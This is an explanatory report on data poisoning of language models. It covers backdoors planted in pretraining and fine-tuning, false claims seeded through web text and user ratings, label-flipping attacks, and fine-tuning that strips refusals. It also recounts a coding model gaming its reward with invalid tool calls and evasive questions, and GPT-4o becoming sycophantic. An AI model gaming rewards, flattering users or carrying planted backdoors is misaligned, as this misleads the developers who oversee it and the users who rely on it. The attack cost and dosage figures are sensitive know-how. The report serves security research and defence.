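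The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when they filled a large part of each batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to take a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data. A batch in this experiment held 1,024 examples. If a tenth of each batch is poisoned, 1,024 poisoned examples last for ten steps, but if half of it is, they last for only two. Because all the examples in a batch share one gradient step, hundreds of similar examples add little to one another, whereas an example in the next batch corrects the error left after the last step. The researchers left this hypothesis for later work to test. The effect would matter little in a real attack from the web, since a few hundred documents scattered through a long training run would rarely land in the same batch.

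The amount of clean text the model had already been trained on made no visible difference either. Souly and colleagues poisoned copies of Pythia about a quarter, half and nearly all of the way through pretraining, with the learning rate held constant. Every copy switched languages reliably after four fully poisoned batches. At first, text resembling the trigger could also set off the backdoor. A short period of clean training largely fixed this, while the backdoor itself faded slowly. Poisoning early in training could therefore leave fewer accidental activations for a developer to notice.

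For fine-tuning, they used the backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with the poisoned ones shuffled in at random. The formula they fitted to the results relates the attack success rate (ASR) to the size of the set, n, and the number of poisoned examples, β:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

To keep the success rate constant, 0.86^β has to shrink as fast as ln n grows. When n rises from 1,000 to 100,000, ln n grows by a factor of only 1.67, so three or four extra poisoned examples make up for it. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same data, so this one summarizes their runs and may not hold outside the range they tested.

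They found the same pattern when they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate mattered much more than the size of the set. In the sets of 1,000, the number of poisoned examples needed fell from 90 at the lowest learning rate to 20 at the highest.

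The order of the training examples affected the attack, and nobody has explained why. In the Llama experiments, 20 poisoned examples could plant a backdoor when they came first, but not when they came after clean fine-tuning. With 100 or more at the end, the attack worked. Souly and colleagues think the clean examples may move the model's parameters to a point from which the bad behaviour is harder to learn. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the clean data grow, but 250 is not a universal threshold, because the number depends on the behaviour and on how the developer trains the model.

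### What later training removes

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, so the experiments do not show that 250 documents can permanently corrupt any model. In the 72 pretraining runs, the poisoned documents were spread throughout training and the researchers measured the result at the end, so no long stretch of clean data followed. In the Pythia runs that did include such a stretch, the backdoor weakened roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples reduced the Llama backdoor's success rate to almost zero.

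Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training on the language-switching models. German answers stood in for harmful behaviour, so the researchers trained the models to answer German questions in English, without showing the trigger. Pythia's attack success rate fell to nearly zero, and 100 examples were enough to bring GPT-3.5 Turbo's below 30%. The result is encouraging, though the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to remove.

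Zhang and colleagues came closer to real practice. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, then put them through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation to make them helpful and safe. Their attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data and pursued one of four aims. These were the effects that remained afterwards:

| Aim | Needs a trigger | Effect after later training |
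|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Repeating private text from the prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handmade attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a chosen product or false fact | No | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

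The third result conflicts with *Sleeper Agents*, where safety training failed to remove the dangerous behaviour. Zhang and colleagues trained their models to refuse the same type of request that the attack relied on, which may have directly counteracted the attack. Their models may also have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly, because they were trained on only about 5% of the full OLMo training data. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models often wrote incoherent text, which is not useful to an attacker, instead of a refusal or a harmful answer.

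Model size is the other gap in the evidence. Olmo 3's mix of 5.9 trillion tokens is about 23 times larger than the largest training set in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and 250 documents would make up only 0.000007% of it. The flat trend from 600 million to 13 billion parameters gives some reason to think the attack would still work at that scale, but that is an extrapolation. Graf and colleagues' 2026 experiments don't fill this gap, since their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, a tenth of the size of Souly and colleagues' largest. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also notes that a model that learns to write gibberish has not learned anything like a policy for finding private data and sending it to an attacker. Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complicated behaviours need more examples.

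### False claims that need no trigger

A planted belief can affect everyone who asks about a subject, including people who have never heard of the attack. It also has to compete with whatever else the training data say about that subject. Suppose the data contain K documents with a true claim and m with a false one, and that the context doesn't show the model which kind it is reading. If p is the probability the model gives to the false claim, the total loss is

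$$L(p) = -m \ln p - K \ln(1-p),$$

which is smallest when p = m/(m + K). With 250 false documents and 250 true ones, p is 0.5. With 250 false and 10,000 true, it is about 0.024. If the developer collects more data and the number of true documents grows, the attacker has to add more false ones to keep up. A secret trigger has no such competition. This simple model suggests that false claims about obscure subjects should be much easier to plant than false claims about famous ones.

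Graf and colleagues tested planted preferences with three pairs of rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. They trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter and measured how often each model gave the higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's chosen company. The table shows the change in this rate from a clean model, in percentage points, when 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned. The token counts are calculated from the size of each training set.

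| Parameters | Poisoned tokens | Change after pretraining | Change after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 26,000 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 150 million | 60,000 | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 260 million | 104,000 | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 709 million | 284,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |

The change after pretraining nearly quadrupled as the absolute amount of poisoned data rose twentyfold. It should have stayed flat if only the share of poisoned data mattered. The increase may have come from the larger amount of poisoned data or from larger models learning more from rare text, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes. At a hundred times the poisoning rate, the change was between 18 and 21 points at every model size.

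Clean fine-tuning then removed most of the effect from the larger models. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its bias and the largest kept less than 15%. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that planted preferences survived in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They used different examples and different later training from Graf and colleagues, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

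Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting destroyed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the plausible false claims.

Such claims could do the most direct harm in medicine. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) put medical misinformation into a standard training dataset. According to *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, Kowatek's blog post about the experiment, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 150,000 false articles on general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They trained six models on poisoned versions of the dataset, then generated 5,400 text samples for medical experts to judge.

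In the best-known test, researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. According to the paper, as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this increased harmful content by 4.8%, and the 2,000 articles required cost $5 to generate. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* puts the share of harmful answers at that poisoning rate at just over 7%. Clean models also make dangerous mistakes, so the increase is the better measure of the poisoning's effect. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by its scores would have had no warning of the poisoning.

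Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would need 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much data, which assumes that the attacker needs to poison a constant share of the data. Souly and colleagues' results might suggest that 2,000 articles would still be enough, which would cost even less, but those results concern backdoors. Alber and colleagues' assumption seems safer here because true statements about vaccines are common on the web and increase in number as a training set grows.

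*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review of how clinics should manage language models, argues that for systems that fetch documents or act as agents, a misleading page read during use is often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

### Poisoning as protest

Some people want to damage AI models in general, as a protest against companies that train on creative work without permission. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing movement whose members discuss flooding the web with misleading or corrupted text, hoping future models will learn from it. Artists use Nightshade, a tool that makes images harder for AI systems to learn from by altering them in ways people barely notice.

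Damaging a model in general is a different task from planting a backdoor, and the share of bad data matters much more. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained pairs of models that differed only in whether a fraction ε of the tokens had been corrupted. They compared the models' perplexity P on clean text and found that the relative damage Δ approximately followed a power law:

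$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues found this surprising because the simplest theory predicts an exponent of 2. Near the bottom of a smooth loss curve, a small amount of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and the loss rises with the square of that distance, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter.

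Halder and colleagues showed how damage could scale with the amount of poison raised to a fractional exponent in a simplified regression model where rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. A cutoff that limits the influence of extreme examples protects the model from poison but also discards some of that information. The best cutoff depends on how much poison there is, which breaks the smoothness that the simple theory relies on. If q measures how quickly extreme examples become rare, the exponent is q/(q + 2) when the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and 2 − 2/q when data are far more plentiful than parameters. For q = 3, these exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so reducing the poison to a hundredth would cut the damage about 16-fold in the first case and about 460-fold in the second. The researchers hypothesize that limited training time works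 like the cutoff in a real language model.

Protesters therefore need a large number of documents. To make up even 0.1% of Olmo 3's training mix, they would have to get 5.9 billion tokens past the filters, or about 3.5 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. A single attacker with a secret trigger might need only a few hundred documents.

There is no good evidence that protest has damaged a commercial model. TechRadar reports no measured effect on one and considers such systems much harder to poison than the movement hopes, because companies filter and review their data. Experiments don't provide any evidence of such damage either, because Zhang, Alber, Graf and Halder and their colleagues all trained their own models, and Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo only as customers of its fine-tuning service. A small effect would be hard to detect from outside, because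 only the company could train a clean copy for comparison.

The damage could also fall on the wrong people. TechRadar points to hospitals, banks and government agencies, whose models are often trained on narrower datasets with fewer checks. Graf and colleagues add that developers who publish their data sources and filters make it easier for attackers to prepare, and that a modest amount of bad text can make up a large share of the online text in a less widely used language.

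## User ratings as a way into training

A user who rates a chatbot's answers sends data straight to the developer, whereas someone who plants text on the web has to get it past a crawler and several filters. But the user has much less control over the data, because they can't write the answer and usually don't know whether the developer will train on the rating. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, describe a widespread view that such ratings are low-risk because they can change a model's tone but not its factual knowledge. Their experiments challenge that view, though they fall well short of showing that one person could reshape a commercial chatbot.

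### How a rating changes the parameters

A rated conversation gives the developer a request, an answer and the user's rating. Developers can use these ratings as a reward signal in reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or train on them directly with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a form of preference tuning. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues designed the method in *KTO* (2024) for data that direct preference optimisation can't use, because direct preference optimisation needs a choice between two answers to the same request. KTO needs only one answer marked good or bad, so it can use a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

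KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation, so a developer may lose little by relying on simple ratings.

Hillel and colleagues used KTO for most of their experiments. Its loss, in the form they give, is

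$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,f)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,1-\sigma\big(f\,\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y)-z_0(x)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad r_\theta(x,y)=\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- **x, y and f** are the request, the model's answer and the rating, with f = +1 for a thumbs-up and f = −1 for a thumbs-down.
- **𝒟** is the collection of rated answers, and **𝔼** is the average over it.
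- **θ** stands for the parameters of the model in training.
- **π_θ(y | x)** is the probability that this model gives answer y to request x, and **π_ref(y | x)** is the same probability for a frozen copy from before the training.
- **r_θ(x, y)** measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. It is positive if the probability has risen and negative if it has fallen.
- **z₀(x)** is the reference point. It equals the average of r over the answers that the current model would give to x, a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
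- **σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)** turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- **β** is a positive number that sets how quickly the loss levels off as r moves away from the reference point. Hillel and colleagues used 0.1.

At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so r and z₀ are both zero and every rated answer has a loss of 0.5. If training doubles the probability of an answer with a thumbs-up, r rises to ln 2, or about 0.69, and the loss falls to about 0.483, assuming z₀ stays near zero. If the same answer had a thumbs-down, doubling its probability would raise the loss to 0.517, so training would make the answer less likely.

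*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a fuller version of the loss that weights answers users liked by λ_D and answers they disliked by λ_U. Setting both to 1 produces the simpler formula. A developer with few thumbs-ups might raise λ_D to compensate, but that would also make an attacker's thumbs-ups count for more.

### Rewarding an answer that appears only some of the time

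A user can reward an answer only after the model has produced it. Ratings can't make a falsehood more frequent if the model never states it or already states it every time. Hillel and colleagues wrote requests that led the model to give the false answer about half the time and marked that answer as good.

A simplified case shows why half is the best rate. Suppose the model has two possible answers to a request and gives the false one with probability p. A single score s sets this probability, so p = σ(s). The user gives a thumbs-up whenever the false answer appears and otherwise leaves no rating. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give the general rule for training on rewards: take the gradient of each sampled answer's log-probability, multiply it by the reward, and average the results. In this case the gradient of ln p with respect to s is 1 − p,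 and the user gets to reward the false answer in a fraction p of attempts. The expected push on the score is therefore

$$p \times (1-p)$$

| Probability of the false answer, p | Push from each thumbs-up, 1 − p | Expected push per attempt, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

At p = 0.01, each thumbs-up has a strong effect, but the user needs about 100 attempts to get one false answer. At p = 0.99, nearly every attempt produces the false answer, but each thumbs-up has little effect. If the user also gives the true answer a thumbs-down whenever it appears, the expected push doubles at every value of p, and one half remains the best rate. At the start of training, KTO shrinks all these pushes to β/4 of their size, because σ has a slope of 1/4 at zero.

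Hillel and colleagues also suggest that their attack works well because it uses requests for which r starts near zero. But r starts at zero for every request, so that can't set these requests apart. The balance between p and 1 − p better explains the choice of requests.

Getting a model to vary its answer turned out to be easy. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, gave the planted answer 43% of the time; Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, 46.67%; and Zephyr 7B, the open-weight model in the main experiments, 68%. The values of p(1 − p) are 0.245, 0.249 and 0.218, all close to the maximum of 0.25. The researchers didn't train GPT-5 on any ratings, so its result shows only that a much stronger model can also be prompted to vary its answer.

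An attacker also needs the rewarded answer to carry over to ordinary conversations, which don't include the attacker's unusual request. The two-option calculation doesn't cover this carry-over. Hillel and colleagues tried to encourage it by including the ordinary question in some of their requests, so that training would link the false answer to the question as well as to the unusual wording around it.

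### What the experiments found

For the standard test, the researchers trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated answers. A tenth of them served the attacker, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data. Without using the attacker's wording, they then asked the model to choose between a true statement and the planted one.

The model chose false statements about invented animals 5% of the time before training and 51% of the time afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's requests had included the ordinary question. In a comparison test, an attacker who could write examples directly into the training data raised the rate to 97%. The researchers also planted false financial news, such as a sudden jump in unemployment, and a preference for code that skips a security check when it connects to a website.

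| Planted behaviour | Attacker's access | Chosen in multiple-choice tests | Produced in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | Writes training examples | 97% | 93% |
| Invented animals | Requests and ratings | 51% | No clear effect |
| Invented animals, with the ordinary question included | Requests and ratings | 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | Requests and ratings | 80.7% | No clear effect |
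| Insecure code | Requests and ratings | 53% | 60% |

Scores on a short general-knowledge benchmark hardly changed, so that test would not have alerted a developer.

The open-ended answers matter more, because people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. The ratings made Zephyr more likely to choose the false statements when they were offered, but it seldom produced them in open-ended answers. With training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 10% to 40% of them poisoned, it went back to its original answers about the animals and the financial news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave planted answers 16% of the time.

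Insecure code was different, and the 60% result is more worrying than the 53% one. Guessing between two options would produce 53% about as easily as an attack would, so that figure means little without the model's starting rate. The 60% result came from the open-ended test, where the model had to write the insecure setting itself. Hillel and colleagues suggest that reinforcing a skill the model already has is easier than making it contradict what it knows. The two-option calculation is consistent with this. Code from the web contains plenty of insecure shortcuts, so the model probably had some tendency to write them before the attack, whereas it had almost no tendency to describe an animal that doesn't exist.

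Versions of the paper differ on how many poisoned ratings the code test used. The July 2025 version gives 2,000 out of 5,000 in its text but 10% of 2,000 in a caption. The later version gives only 10% of 2,000, or 200. Only 200 fits the paper's discussion, according to which hundreds of examples are enough. The July version also gives two starting rates for the invented animals, 0.05% and 5%, while the later version gives only 5%. The attack made a large difference from either starting rate, but the discrepancy over the code test is more serious because 2,000 ratings would be much more work for one person than 200.

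The researchers also repeated the animal test with direct preference optimisation and called the effects comparable, but the numbers look much weaker. They report planted content in 5% of open-ended answers. They also report planted choices at 11% "relative to model prior to any fine tuning", which could mean a rate of 11% or a rise of 11 points. The result suggests that direct preference optimisation doesn't block the attack completely, but not that all rating-based methods are equally vulnerable.

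### Why the number of opposing ratings matters

In the financial-news test, Hillel and colleagues varied the amounts of poisoned and clean feedback separately. A hundred poisoned examples had a statistically significant effect. Even when these were mixed with 10,000 clean examples, the model chose the false news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. They conclude that the absolute number of poisoned ratings matters most, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors planted during pretraining.

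Their explanation is that poisoned ratings all push in one direction, while clean ratings mostly push in unrelated directions and so don't cancel the poison. But the clean ratings came from a general collection of questions and answers, so few, if any, would have counted against the same false headlines. On a real service, many people ask about the stock market or unemployment, and some would give a wrong answer a thumbs-down. An attacker would then have to outweigh the other ratings on that subject, even if the millions of ratings on cooking and homework made no difference. Obscure subjects should be easier targets for the same reason that false claims about them are easier to plant in pretraining data.

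The experimental setup also helped the attacker in other ways. Hillel and colleagues built the rated examples themselves, with fixed labels, instead of collecting clicks from a working service, where the company might remove repetitive requests before training. They also trained only an adapter. Sun and colleagues found much higher attack success rates when training adapters than when training all the parameters, although their attack used written examples instead of ratings. Hillel and colleagues report results only for Zephyr, though they say they cross-checked with Qwen.

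### Raters and suppliers with more control

Earlier research on poisoned preferences mostly assumed an attacker with better access, such as a paid annotator or a company that supplies comparison data. Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) described a backdoor that removes a model's refusals. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner and colleagues studied attackers who add poisoned comparisons to a dataset, and Fu and colleagues created *PoisonBench* (2024) to measure how vulnerable different models are to poisoned data. Hillel and colleagues point out that attackers in this research typically control both the request and the answer, whereas their own attacker has to work with the answers the model gives.

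A dishonest annotator can flip a label, marking the worse of two answers as the better one. The effect of a flip depends on the rest of the training, so an attacker who wants a particular outcome has to work out which labels to change. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a shortcut for choosing them in a simplified model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features.

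Let v be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, and let q, a number between 0 and 1, be higher the more strongly the model already agrees with the label. In direct preference optimisation, the honest label contributes a gradient of −β(1 − q)v, and the flipped label contributes βqv. The difference between them is

$$\beta q v - \big[-\beta(1-q)v\big] = \beta v$$

The effect of flipping a label doesn't depend on the model's current estimate, q, because q cancels out. If q is 0.9, the honest label pushes with a strength of 0.1 in one direction and the flipped label with 0.9 in the other, in units of βv. If q is 0.5, each pushes with 0.5. The difference is 1 in both cases, so an attacker can calculate the effect of every flip before training starts.

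The attacker then needs the smallest set of flips whose effects add up to the desired change. Finding this set is extremely hard in general, so Yang and colleagues developed two approximate methods. The faster one repeatedly picks the flip that best matches the part of the change still missing. To test both methods, they flipped seven labels among 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, calculated the change these flips would produce, and used each method to search for the flips that would produce it. Both methods found all seven, and the faster one took about a seventh of a millisecond.

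The test favoured the attacker, since Yang and colleagues had made sure that a solution existed and seven flips were 14% of the labels. The exact cancellation also fails for real language models, because their features change during training. The attacker must know the whole dataset to choose the best flips. A supplier might know it, but a paid rater sees only the comparisons they judge. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses the same calculation for a defence that removes or downweights the comparisons whose flips would have the largest effect.

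This mathematics also helps to explain why results about poisoned ratings can seem to conflict. The minimum number of flips grows with the gradient the attacker has to cancel, which adds up over all the honest comparisons that oppose the target. Yang and colleagues cite a similar theoretical result by Nika and colleagues (2025), in which an attacker who adds new comparisons to steer a model towards a chosen policy needs a number that grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. A policy covers the model's behaviour on every request, so honest data oppose the attacker almost everywhere. But hardly any honest data oppose a false headline that no honest rater has seen, so a hundred ratings can have a large effect.

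### How users' ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic

The clearest evidence that ratings can change a commercial model is an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, which involved no attacker. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, 27 April, staff could see that something had gone wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

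OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT‑4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

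Adding user ratings to the reward can change which answer training favours. In a made-up example, an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.8. If w is the share of the total reward that comes from ratings, the honest answer's reward is 1.0 − 0.6w and the flattering answer's is 0.7 + 0.1w. Training favours the honest answer until w reaches about 0.43, and the flattering one after that. This can happen without anyone submitting a dishonest rating or changing their mind, because the developer has changed only the weight.

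OpenAI's tests failed to stop the release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to a trial in which a small group of users seemed to like the update. Such trials measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A model that has learned to collect thumbs-ups will tend to do well on that measure, so OpenAI was partly judging the update by the same signal that had helped make it sycophantic.

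The episode is good evidence that ratings can make a widely used model worse, but it doesn't show how large their effect was. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings. The episode is also weak evidence of what one person could do. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the ratings mattered because many users shared a taste for agreement. Unlike the people who got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse, these users weren't trying to change the model.

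OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. These measures should help with a fault that is visible across many conversations, but an attacker who changed the model's answers on one obscure subject would be much harder to catch this way.

### Products that train on their users continuously

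OpenAI prepared its update as a separate release and had several days to notice the problem, but some products now update their models several times a day. The code editor Cursor does this with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, and Composer, which carries out larger coding tasks. The programmer's normal behaviour serves as the rating for both, so neither needs a thumbs-up button.

For Tab, the rating is whether the programmer accepts a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in September 2025 that the model handled more than 400 million requests a day, and that Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If programmers accept a suggestion with probability a, showing it earns on average

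$$0.75a - 0.25(1-a) = a - 0.25$$

The model therefore learns to show suggestions that programmers accept more than a quarter of the time. The resulting version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of what an attacker would need. Suppose honest programmers accept a bad suggestion 10% of the time and the attacker's accounts always accept it. To lift the overall rate above 25%, the attacker's accounts would have to receive more than a sixth of all showings of the suggestion. That means over a million acceptances if the suggestion appears 6 million times, but only 11 if it appears 60 times. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, and such a rare suggestion might have little effect on a large training batch. Still, Tab's total number of users would greatly overstate how well honest users protect an unusual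 programming library.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how Cursor trains its Composer model on users' reactions. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current model, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model's parameters. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a test with real users, programmers kept the improved model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages than with the earlier model.

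Cursor tests each new version of Composer before release and monitors how its behaviour changes. These checks have caught cases in which Composer earned better rewards without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model had called a tool, such as a file reader, with an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty for failing. The developers fixed this by counting the invalid commands as bad examples. In another case, the model began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Monitoring showed a steep fall in edits, and the developers changed the reward.

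These safeguards deal with a model that exploits a badly designed reward. Neither of Cursor's two accounts describes a check for users who deliberately give misleading feedback, though the company may have unpublished checks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users are hard to fool because they are trying to get work done, and that a reward that captures what users want will produce a better model. That is a reasonable argument about honest users, but it doesn't cover someone who deliberately accepts insecure code, or an honest programmer who accepts it because it runs and they haven't noticed the flaw.

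Composer's training requires large batches, which make any one person's influence smaller. Cursor's plan to adapt the model to particular organisations could reverse this, since one employee among 50 supplies a far larger share of the feedback than one customer among all of Cursor's users. Frequent updates let an attacker find out within hours whether an attempt has worked, but new feedback from honest users arrives just as quickly and may undo it. Hillel and colleagues tested only one round of training, so their results can't show which effect would be stronger.

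Other developers can build similar systems. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to an open-source training framework, describes the same use of accepted and rejected code suggestions. In this setup, a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer makes some other edit or doesn't press the Tab key within 10 seconds.

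## Retraining by customers and by people who download a model

Customers and people who download a model choose the training data themselves, so they don't have to outweigh honest users' ratings or get a web page past a filter. They change only their own copy of the model, but they can harm others by using that copy or passing it on.

### Who controls the training

A company that sells fine-tuning keeps each customer's copy of the model on its own computers, so it can screen the training examples, add some of its own, test the finished copy, monitor its use and switch it off. But *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) points out that screening means inspecting customers' data, which may be private or commercially valuable.

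Nobody has that kind of control over an open-weight model. The developer may never learn that someone has retrained it. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer can't see whether people obey it.

| | Fine-tuning service | Reinforcement learning service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider supplies | Example answers | Tasks and a program that scores answers | Everything except the starting model |
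| Who runs the training | Provider | Provider | The outsider |
| What the provider can check | Examples, finished copy, later use | Answers, scores, finished copy, later use | Nothing after the download |
| Whether the provider can withdraw the copy | Yes | Yes, if it hosts the copy | No |

### How ten examples removed a model's refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, on their own computers. They trained each model for five passes over a set of 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then sent the models 330 different harmful requests from 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share graded 5, the most harmful.

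| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by training it on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20. For Llama, all ten examples fit in one batch, so the attack took only five gradient steps. They also found that neither screening a customer's data nor testing the finished model reliably caught such attacks. Souly and colleagues later used just dozens of examples to make a model stop refusing only when a trigger was present.

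Refusals are easy to remove because safety training mostly changes whether a model uses its knowledge, rather than removing that knowledge. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises three explanations from recent research, which could all be true at once. Safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer, it may depend on a small part of the model's parameters, and further training may pull the model back towards what it learned in pretraining, which used far more data. The first explanation fits the experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which teaching Llama models to begin with "Sure" was often enough to get a harmful answer.

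A model that no longer refuses harmful requests may still behave ethically in other situations.

### Losing refusals by accident

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. After one pass through Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of the most harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. After Dolly, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama 2's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly. These increases are much smaller than those from harmful examples, but they can affect a customer who only wants a better tutor for schoolchildren and assumes the original safety training is still in place.

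The gradient step helps to explain how harmless examples can do this. Let g_task be the gradient of the loss on the customer's examples, and g_refuse the gradient of the loss on refusing harmful requests. One small training step on the customer's data changes the refusal loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{refuse}} \approx -\eta \; g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{refuse}}$$

where η is the learning rate and the dot measures how far the two gradients point the same way. If they point in unrelated directions, the product is near zero and refusals hardly change. If they partly oppose each other, the product is negative and the refusal loss rises. With a product of −0.6 and a learning rate of 0.1, for example, it rises by 0.06 in a single step. A collection in which the assistant does nearly everything people ask could easily produce such a conflict, and if it contains no refusals, nothing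 in it pushes the other way.

The formula also suggests that some harmless examples should damage safety more than others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes work by He and colleagues (2024), who selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations or gradients, and found that training on them weakened safety. In Qi and colleagues' tests, higher learning rates and smaller batches also generally caused more damage, but more passes through the data did not always do so.

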